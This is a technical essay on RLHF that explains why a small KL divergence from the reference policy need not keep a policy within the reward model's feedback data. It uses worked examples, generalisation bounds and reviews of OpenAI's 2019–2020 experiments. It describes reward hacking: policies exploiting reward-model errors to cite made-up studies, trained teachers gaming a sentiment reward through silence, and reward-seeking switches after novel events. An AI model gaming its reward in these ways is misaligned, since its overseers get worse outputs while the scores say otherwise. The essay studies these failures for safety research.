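# The KL reference policy and the data behind a reward model: why staying near one need not mean staying within the other

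## The KL penalty and the three distributions it is assumed to join

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. People, or a model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and the method remains one stage in training chat models.

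In the last stage of most versions of RLHF, the trainers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. They measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Many accounts justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the language model writing responses on which the reward model can be trusted. Whether it does depends on three probability distributions over responses: those the reward model learned from, those its makers tested it on, and those the fixed earlier version tends to write. Different people often choose these distributions at different times.

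### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every response y that might follow a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy and write it π(y|x). RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on prompts paired with good responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a recipe for the InstructGPT period that uses about 10,000 such examples.

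Next comes the feedback. Labellers read two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, which leaves a triple: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The reward model r(x,y) has to turn many such triples into a score for single responses. It does so through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which only the difference between two scores counts:

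P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Trainers fit it by minimising the average, over all the triples, of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Since the loss only compares responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the zero point of the score is arbitrary. More important here, the loss includes only responses that were shown to a labeller. The network can score other responses too, but those scores are extrapolations.

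### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The average E runs over the prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance, and β sets the price of moving away from it. For a single prompt,

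KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Trainers estimate the sum by sampling a response from π, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (word fragments) under each model, and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's. This gives a figure for the whole response, so if the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference's by an average of 0.05 per token, a 200-token response comes to 10 nats. At 10 nats, the policy gives its own responses, on a geometric average, about 22,000 (e^10) times the probability that the reference gives them.

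The order of the two arguments matters. The penalty is an average over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often writes responses the reference would almost never write, and infinite when the policy can write a response the reference cannot. It is small when the policy only stops writing some of the reference's responses. For example, a policy that keeps one tenth of the reference's responses, by probability, in their original proportions and drops the rest has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. In the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), its divergence is infinite.

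The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for r(x,y) and put the result back into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π_opt. Lambert derives the formula this way, and Zhao gets the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

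If training ran to its end, the result would therefore be the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A large β leaves the reference almost unchanged, while a small one concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can write. At β = 0.1, an ordinary setting, a score gap of 1 (the gap at which labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time) shifts the odds between two responses by a factor of e^10. Errors in the score are exponentiated too, so if the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, that response gets about 150 times the weight it should relative to responses with correct scores.

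This formula contains only π_ref, r and β, so the distribution of the responses that labellers compared affects the outcome only through r. That distribution determines where the reward model had data and where it had to extrapolate.

### Who chooses the distributions

The feedback distribution, μ, is the distribution of responses that people or a labelling model compared. Whoever organises the data collection chooses μ before the reward model exists, by deciding which models or people write the responses. In the pipeline that Bista (2026) presents as canonical in *Reinforcement Learning*, the supervised fine-tuned model writes them. Zhao mentions that the rejected response can also come from an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator or a set of human-written alternatives. The choice limits what the reward model can learn. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously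 bad, the reward model may learn refusals and formatting but no subtle distinctions of truthfulness.

The validation distribution, ν, is the distribution of responses used to measure the reward model's accuracy. If trainers test on a random held-out part of their own comparisons, ν equals μ. If they use a public test set instead, its builders chose ν, possibly long before and without knowledge of the policy now in training.

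The team running the reinforcement learning chooses π_ref, normally at the start of that stage. According to Lambert, it is most often the supervised fine-tuned model but can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to stabilise such training, resets the reference to the best model found so far.

The procedure does not force these choices to agree, but theoretical work sometimes makes two of them agree by definition. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) explicitly assumes that π_ref generates the responses in the reward model's training data, so μ = π_ref. A team that collected its comparisons from some other model cannot make that assumption.

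The same paper is less restrictive about prompts, and gives the labelled prompts and the prompts used to evaluate the policy separate distributions. In practice there can be three distributions, one each for the prompts that labellers worked on, the test set, and the reinforcement learning stage. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and did not document whether the stages shared any. The KL penalty does not protect against a change of prompts, because it compares two policies on the same prompt. A policy identical to its reference has zero divergence on every prompt, including kinds of prompt that no labeller worked on.

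### What validation measures

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score on pairs from ν. Because accuracy is an average over pairs, it can stay high even when the model always misjudges a rare kind of response. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, except that it always ranks one kind of flawed response above the better response. If that kind appears in 2% of the test pairs, accuracy falls from 80% to 78.4%. With a thousand test pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the drop would be hard to tell from noise. But a policy trained on this reward model gains reward by writing the flawed response, and may end up writing it most of the time.

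Accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. A response that wrongly wins its comparison by 0.1 and one that wrongly wins by 5 both count as one error, but the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β). A reward model can do well on the test and still make the few large overestimates that matter most under optimization.

Zhao uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the responses that produced the comparison data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. Trainers can measure the first with data they already have. Measuring the second requires new judgements of the policy's responses, which change as training goes on.

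### The common claim, and the penalty's other purposes

The belief that the penalty closes this gap goes back to OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2020, and people still hold it. Zhao writes that the KL term keeps the optimised policy "near the region where the reward model was trained". Bista calls the term the trust region of RLHF and warns that without it the policy can exploit the reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the KL term in the standard objective as preventing overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls.

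Zhao's sentence combines two claims. The first is that the policy stays near π_ref, which the penalty does bring about, with a strength set by β. The second is that π_ref lies in the region where the reward model was trained, which depends entirely on how the comparisons were collected. In Bista's pipeline the second claim is true by construction, because the supervised fine-tuned model wrote the responses and then serves as the reference. For any other pipeline it needs evidence. Zhao is more careful later in the chapter, writing that stronger optimization can take the policy to responses unlike the labelled ones and that KL control does not guarantee safety under distribution shift.

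A different objection applies even when the reference policy matches the feedback data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that restricting the policy to a smaller neighbourhood still leaves it maximising a flawed score. On this view, the penalty is a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from the score's flaws without correcting them.

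None of this makes the penalty useless, because it has other work to do. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y|x)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The second term rewards responses that the reference finds likely, and so favours fluent text in the style the model already had. The first rewards variety. Without the penalty, the best policy for a prompt would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Both effects would remain if the reward model had learned from entirely different data.

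The KL penalty protects variety less than it appears to, because of the direction of the divergence discussed earlier. *ARMOR* observes that a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcut responses with only a small KL penalty, as long as the reference also produces them. If a policy keeps only responses that make up a tenth of the reference's probability mass, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, it has a divergence of 2.3 nats, which is modest for a whole response.

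Stability is another reason to keep the KL penalty. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), says that the penalty helps stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy. Practitioners also monitor the divergence because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Some evidence also links drift to forgetting. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96).

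Some recent training shows whether developers consider these other purposes enough reason to keep the penalty. When a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, there is no learned reward model and so no region where it must be trusted. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes several such recipes for models that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. The other purposes are real, but several teams have judged that they don't justify the penalty's drawbacks. Most implementations with learned reward models still include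 the penalty as of 2026, which suggests that the claim about the reward model is a large part of the reason for using it there.

That claim can be put exactly. For any feedback distribution μ,

KL(π‖μ) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[log(π_ref(y|x) / μ(y|x))]

The penalty limits the first term on the right. The second is an average over the policy's own responses, and it measures how much more likely they are under the reference than under μ, the distribution of responses that trained the reward model. This term is zero if μ = π_ref. Otherwise training can raise it while the first term stays small, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under μ. The same identity holds if we replace μ with ν, the distribution of responses that tested the reward model. Theorists use a separate quantity, called the coverage coefficient, to study how a mismatch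 can affect the reward model's average error. When, then, does a small KL(π‖π_ref) imply that π stays within μ or ν?

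## A worked example with three kinds of response

In this example, every response to a single prompt is one of three kinds. A is a short correct answer, B is a longer correct answer, and C makes a false claim and cites a made-up study for it. The probabilities below are invented. The trainers tested the reward model on held-out comparisons, so ν equals μ.

| Kind | π_ref | μ = ν | π | π/π_ref | π/μ |
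|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5999 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.4000 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 20 | 2,000 |

The trained policy still writes A or B 80% of the time, and it lies close to its reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.50 log(0.50/0.70) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.29) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.01) = 0.44 nats

Its divergence from the feedback distribution is three times as large:

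KL(π‖μ) = 0.50 log(0.50/0.5999) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.4000) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.0001) = 1.34 nats

### What the penalty leaves out

The difference of 0.90 nats is the term E_π[log(π_ref/μ)] from the end of the previous section. It comes from averaging log(π/μ) = log(π/π_ref) + log(π_ref/μ) over the policy's responses. C contributes 0.92 nats, and the contributions of A and B nearly cancel.

If the labellers had never seen a C, KL(π‖μ) would be infinite, but the trainers would still compute the same 0.44 nats. Exact zero probabilities occur in practice. A language model gives every string some probability, but many teams generate responses with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some strings never appear.

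The gap also exists before training starts, when π equals π_ref and the penalty is zero. The reference already produces C 100 times as often as C appears in the feedback. About 10 of 100,000 labelled responses would be of kind C, compared with about 1,000 of 100,000 samples from the reference. Despite this gap, KL(π_ref‖μ) is only 0.06 nats, because C makes up 1% of the reference's responses and its large log ratio, 4.6, hardly affects the average. Training raises the weight on that ratio from 0.01 to 0.20. As a result, the trained policy is 1.34 nats from the feedback, far more than the sum of the reference's divergence from the feedback (0.06 nats) and the policy's divergence from the reference (0.44 nats).

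The penalty does limit KL(π‖μ) if π_ref(y|x) is at most c times μ(y|x) for every response. The omitted term is then at most log c for any policy. When μ equals π_ref, c is 1 and the term is zero. In the example, c is 100 and log c is 4.6 nats, so the limit is weak.

### A reward that leads to this policy

Why would a policy come to write C a fifth of the time? Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward that makes a chosen policy optimal:

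r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + constant

At β = 0.1, the policy in the table is the optimum for a reward model that scores A at 0.67, B at 0.70 and C at 1.00. Suppose the true values are 0.62, 0.65 and 0. The reward model then overrates A and B by about 0.05 each, and C by the largest amount the scale allows. Training raises the average score from 0.68 to 0.74 but lowers average true quality from 0.62 to 0.51, so overoptimization occurs even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is less than half a nat.

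A stronger penalty helps only partly. With β at 0.2, C falls to 4.8% of responses and true quality rises to 0.60, still below the reference's 0.62. No value of β can reduce C below the 1% that the reference gives it, because C has the highest score. If the trainers had instead measured the penalty from μ and kept β at 0.1, the optimal policy would have written C 0.24% of the time, and true quality would have risen to 0.63.

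### How far a tested error can grow

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response, its score minus the true value. The testers know something about e on responses from μ, and the trainers need to know its average under π. The ratio w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) converts one average into the other:

E_π[e] = Σ_y π(y) e(y) = Σ_y μ(y) w(y) e(y) = E_μ[w e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

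|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_μ[w²] × √E_μ[e²]

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on μ. Since w averages 1 under μ, E_μ[w²] = 1 + E_μ[(w − 1)²]. The last term is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖μ), so the first factor is √(1 + χ²(π‖μ)), which is called the coverage coefficient. The average error under π is therefore at most the coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square error on μ, provided μ gives some probability to every response π can produce.

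Suppose the test on μ found a root-mean-square error of 0.05, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The coverage coefficient is

√(0.50²/0.5999 + 0.30²/0.4000 + 0.20²/0.0001) = √400.6 = 20.0

and the bound is 1.0. An error can't exceed 1 on this scale anyway, so the bound is vacuous. C alone accounts for 400 of the 400.6. If the testers had measured the same 0.05 on responses from π_ref, the coefficient would have been √4.67 = 2.16 and the bound 0.11.

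They would not have measured the same 0.05, though. Return to the reward model whose error is 1 on C and 0.049 elsewhere:

- on μ, the root-mean-square error is √(0.9999 × 0.049² + 0.0001 × 1²) = 0.05
- on π_ref, it is √(0.99 × 0.049² + 0.01 × 1²) = 0.11
- under π, the average error is 0.80 × 0.049 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.24

Testing on the reference before any training would have given an error more than twice the one reported. It would also have provided a useful warning, since 2.16 × 0.111 is 0.24, almost exactly the policy's error.

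Testing on a finite sample makes the problem even harder to detect. A sample of 1,000 responses from μ has a 90% chance of containing no C responses, and the testers would then report 0.049 with no sign of a problem. A sample of the same size from π_ref would contain about ten C responses.

The bound of 1.0 is loose here because the scale has a ceiling. For the policy's average error to reach 1.0, the error on C would have to be about 5. With errors capped at 1, a tested error of 0.05 allows a policy average of at most 0.24, which this reward model reaches. When errors lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality also implies that the average error under π exceeds the average under π_ref by at most √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2), or 0.47 at 0.44 nats. This guarantee is loose, and it depends on an error measured on the reference. Raw reward-model scores usually have no ceiling, and if their errors are heavy-tailed,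 so that very large overestimates are not rare enough, even a matched reference may give little protection.

Squared error is an idealisation because computing it requires the true values, and comparisons show only which response people preferred. It also counts a constant added to every score for a prompt as an error, even though the constant doesn't change the optimal policy.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, define context coverage as the share of all possible prompts that appear in the feedback data, and output coverage as the share of possible responses to those prompts that appear there. Both shares are tiny, so even a reward model that fits its data perfectly is underdetermined, since many functions agree on the labelled responses and most of them are wrong elsewhere. But these shares are a poor guide to how much harm follows, because feedback data can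 omit nearly every possible string and still include nearly everything that a particular policy writes. The coverage coefficient weights responses by probability for this reason.

Chaudhari and colleagues also derive a formula for the performance lost to a faulty reward. For each prompt outside the feedback data, it adds up the differences between exp(r/β) under the true reward and under the learned one, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities and the true reward. They conclude that a larger β reduces the harm but keeps the policy closer to its starting model, which loses some of the benefit of training. For prompts inside the feedback data, they assume the learned reward is correct on every response. The formula would therefore give a loss of zero in the three-response example, where the labellers had worked on the prompt but had almost never seen a C.

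### When the feedback is broader than the reference

The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose labellers compared responses from many models, and the trainers then fine-tuned a reference on a narrow set of examples. Call the kinds of response D, E and F, with

π_ref = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), μ = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), π = (0.10, 0.45, 0.45)

This policy is 3.20 nats from its reference but only 0.23 nats from the feedback. The term that the penalty omits is negative, at −2.97. The coverage coefficient with respect to μ is 1.17, so if the tested error is 0.05, the average error under π is at most 0.059. By that measure, this policy is much safer than the one at 0.44 nats.

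A trainer who watched only KL(π‖π_ref) would draw the opposite conclusion. Under a limit of 0.44 nats, the policy could give E and F together at most about 25% of its probability, although they made up 60% of the responses that labellers compared. A penalty has a similar effect. If the reward model correctly scores D at 0.5 and E and F at 0.7, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces E or F only 13% of the time, compared with 92% if the penalty were measured from μ. The penalty measured from π_ref therefore limits an improvement that the feedback data support.

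### The generalisation bounds of Tang, Chen and He

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, by Tang, Chen and He, builds the change-of-measure bound into a larger result. It limits the gap between the objective that trainers estimate from samples, using the learned reward, and the objective they would like to know, which uses the true reward. The estimate rests on n prompts with K responses to each. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the trainers clip each log ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) to the range from −τ to τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of

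- a sampling error, (1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))]
- a reward shift error, the coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution
- a clipping error, β times the average amount by which clipping changes ℓ under π

With 10,000 prompts, one response to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.09. Their analysis favours one response per prompt when every response takes the same resources. If every prompt were like the one with responses A, B and C, the reward shift error would be 1.0 and the clipping error would be zero, because no log ratio would exceed 3.0. Evaluating on more prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the reward shift error.

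Clipping also affects the penalty. Trainers clip because a few responses with extreme ratios make the estimate noisy, but training has changed the probability of these responses the most. With τ at 2, C's log ratio of 3.0 would count as 2, and the estimated penalty would drop from 0.44 to 0.24 nats. Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the share of clipped responses equals twice the bracketed sum in the sampling error, which is 6% with the figures above. C makes up 20% of the policy's responses, more than that share, so the rule would put τ at 3.0 and leave C unclipped.

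The result holds for a policy chosen before the evaluation, but trainers often compare several checkpoints and keep the best. A second theorem covers this case using PAC-Bayes methods, which add a term that grows with how far a choice made after seeing the data departs from one fixed beforehand. For a choice among M checkpoints, the term is log M, added under the square roots of the sampling error. Choosing the best of 20 raises the sampling error from 0.09 to 0.12. The reward shift error has no such term and depends only on the policy the trainers choose.

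The coverage coefficient covers prompts as well as responses, and Tang and colleagues separate the two. Let ρ_label be the distribution of the prompts that labellers worked on, and ρ the distribution of the prompts on which the policy is evaluated. The ratio for a prompt and response together is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response, and it follows that the coverage coefficient is at most C_prompt × C_pol, where

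C_prompt = √E[(ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))²], averaged over labelled prompts

C_pol = the largest value, over labelled prompts, of √E[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))²], averaged over responses from π_ref

Suppose coding questions made up 5% of the labelled prompts but make up half of the later ones. Then C_prompt is 2.29. A policy identical to π_ref has a C_pol of 1 and a KL divergence of zero, but the change in prompts alone raises the limit on its average error from 0.05 to 0.11. Separating C_prompt from C_pol helps with diagnosis, because a team can fix a shortage of coding prompts without changing the policy. The resulting limit is pessimistic, however, because the prompt with the worst coverage determines C_pol for all of them.

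Tang and colleagues assume that μ = π_ref. When the two differ, C_pol must be calculated with μ instead of the KL reference. In the three-response example, using the KL reference gives a coefficient of 2.16. Multiplying this by 0.05, the error measured on μ, gives 0.11, which looks like an upper limit on the policy's average error, but that error is actually 0.24. The correct coefficient is 20.0, which gives a bound of 1.0 and so guarantees nothing.

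New preference data can lower the bound in two ways. More comparisons can lower the error on the training distribution, and comparisons of responses closer to the policy's own can lower the coverage coefficient. Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

### A reference that only imitates a trusted policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a gap of the same form in a different defence of the penalty, with the trusted human policy in place of μ. This defence doesn't rely on reward-model coverage. It argues that the reference imitates people, people don't do certain terrible things, and so a policy close to the reference won't do them either.

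Imitation training keeps KL(trusted‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. Together they still don't limit KL(policy‖trusted), because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trained policy is identical to the reference, and both take some action 5% of the time that the trusted policy never takes. Then KL(policy‖reference) is zero and KL(trusted‖reference) is 0.05 nats, but KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite.

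Their main theorem explains why an imitator would give probability to things its demonstrators never do. They study an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that computes it. The imitator observes a trusted demonstrator until an event occurs that has never happened before. For every program that predicts the demonstrator well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts behaviour that nearly maximises the reward. Past data cannot separate the two, so the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the shorter one's weight, where Δ is the extra length needed to describe the event, the reward and the target value. Together, these longer programs give near-maximal reward seeking at least a 2^(−Δ) share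 of the imitator's weight, so a policy that switches to it at the event has a KL divergence from the imitator below a fixed multiple of Δ.

If the reward and the event are simple, Δ is small. The bound doesn't depend on what the demonstrator is actually like, or directly on how long the imitator watched. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet happened, and they do so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also copy the reference, adding no KL divergence, until something new happens, and then use its whole KL allowance.

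The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist within a small KL budget, but not whether training would find one. Solomonoff induction also cannot run on any computer, which Cohen and colleagues name as the main limitation of their negative results. They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. One copy played a student, and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. After each student reply, the policy received a reward based on how positive a small sentiment classifier scored the reply. The reference policy was Mixtral without further training.

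An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became negligible compared with the reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and dropped one of the four because the policy had gained much less reward than in the others.

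The trained teachers learned to say nothing. Each silent student turn earned a neutral reward of 0.5, and silent turns are short, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few turns to switch to silence. After that, the reference policy also assigned silence a high probability, since a language model tends to continue a pattern, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teachers 84.7% of the time and to those of the 20-nat teachers 88.7% of the time. In 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the divergence per token was halved, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to monitor the total KL divergence.

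The step from there to the trusted policy is an estimate. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 (e^10) of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They infer that the policy is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model trained on that data. The inference is reasonable, but nobody can compute the policy's divergence from that process, because the process has no formula. The experiment also doesn't confirm the part of the theorem about reward, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy.

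Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference copies the trusted policy perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

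Cohen and colleagues propose using a different reference, a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. In the terms used earlier, c is 1, and any limit on KL from this reference is also a limit on KL from the trusted policy. Wherever the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help instead of acting. When the paper appeared, nobody knew a practical way to compute such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

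## OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2020, where the claim was first made

The claim that the KL penalty keeps a policy where its reward model can be trusted dates from 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty prevents the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. They also expected the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and, on tasks where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

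The same paper warns that if the trained policy becomes very different from the original model, the reward model faces a "large distributional shift", because it learned from the original model's samples and now has to score the policy's. The paper proposes collecting new labels on the policy's own responses to address this. The claim and the warning can both hold only if the penalty is strong enough to prevent the shift, and the summarization results suggest that it wasn't.

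Both OpenAI papers cite an earlier paper for their penalty, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques et al., 2019). Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on recorded conversations while penalising distance from a pretrained model. The penalised models wrote plausible language and became more cheerful and polite, and people rated them higher than the baselines. This is evidence that the penalty improves conversations, but it does not establish whether a learned reward model stays accurate near the pretrained model.

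### Offline and online feedback

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 as both the starting policy and the KL reference. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt with 24 tokens of either happy or vividly descriptive text. In two other tasks, it summarized Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or CNN/Daily Mail news articles. Labellers picked the best of four samples, and the reward model learned to predict their choice through a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula.

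In the offline version, labellers saw only samples from the original model. In the online version, they also saw samples from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. The team planned to collect three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of training and 99% by the nine-tenths point. An online reward model therefore learned from samples produced by the original model and many successive policies, but few of the labelled samples came from the last policies.

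Offline feedback comes close to the ideal case, μ = π_ref, but a filter made the two distributions differ. To make labelling easier, the team showed people only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at the full stop. The policy could still write continuations without one in that range. The team knew about this difference and gave such continuations a fixed score of −1 instead of relying on the KL penalty. Summaries had a similar rule about line breaks.

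On the style tasks, an automatic controller adjusted β to hold the divergence at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. Runs with the same β had sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. On summarization the team fixed β instead, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

### What 10 nats allows

If an event has probability p under the reference policy, another policy can make it certain with a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference. Ten nats is therefore enough for an event with probability e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and six nats is enough for one with probability 1 in 403.

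The main offline style models learned from 5,000 comparisons, which contained at most 20,000 continuations. Even if all of these were sampled from the reference, a type of response with probability 1 in 22,000 would appear 0.9 times on average, and there is a 40% chance that it would not appear at all. A policy on the 10-nat budget could therefore produce only responses of a type that labellers had seen once or never. Whether it does depends on how the reward model scores them. On a 6-nat budget, the corresponding type of response would appear about 50 times.

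In an experiment with an artificial reward, the penalty kept the policy's fiction readable at these distances. The team trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its score as the reward for continuing fiction. Without a penalty, the policy wrote gibberish, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. An entropy bonus did not help.

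This may be the clearest case in the paper of the penalty working, even though the reference wrote fiction and the reward classifier was trained on product reviews. The penalty made the text fluent, but it did not make the classifier a good measure of happiness in fiction. Labellers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the classifier-trained one in 77% of contexts. Part of that gap may exist because the classifier measured how favourable a review was, while the human comparisons measured how happy a story was.

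A bug showed the same thing. A change to the code reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model sought the worst-rated text while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

### Offline matched online on style and lost on summaries

To compare two policies, the team took 1,024 excerpts or articles and asked three labellers to compare the policies' outputs for each. On sentiment, the offline and online models each won half the time. On descriptiveness, the online model won 52% to 48%, which is within sampling error. Offline models trained on 20,000 labels were hardly better than those trained on 5,000. For these tasks, feedback on samples from the reference policy was enough at KL divergences of 6 and 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues suggest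 that style tasks may need very little data, since earlier work had found that pretrained models learn to classify sentiment from a few labelled examples.

On summarization, with 60,000 labels for each model, the online model won 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on news. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR without explaining the difference. The 64% is the safer figure because it comes from the table of results, which also states how the comparison was made. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post announcing the work, says offline collection for summaries performed poorly.

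With 1,024 articles, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so sampling alone can't explain a 64:36 split. The larger source of error is randomness between training runs, which the team could not estimate because repeating runs with human labels was too expensive. On TL;DR, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the online model with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should help, which suggests that chance can push a result ten points below 50%. The offline model's deficits of 14 and 15 points are larger than that and similar across two datasets, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

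Automatic scores only partly support the online model's advantage. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, the online model scored about three points higher on news and 0.1 points higher on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues caution that even the three-point gap may be largely noise.

### What the labellers rewarded

The online summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of their sentences on TL;DR and about 98% on news. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries. The researchers disagreed, and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labellers had taken a shortcut by checking whether a summary copied, which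 is faster than checking whether it is good.

This complicates the comparison between offline and online feedback. The same pool of labellers trained the reward models and judged the final policies, so the online model may have won partly because it had learned to copy so thoroughly. But copying also helps accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 online TL;DR summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 from the original model, and noticed that the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

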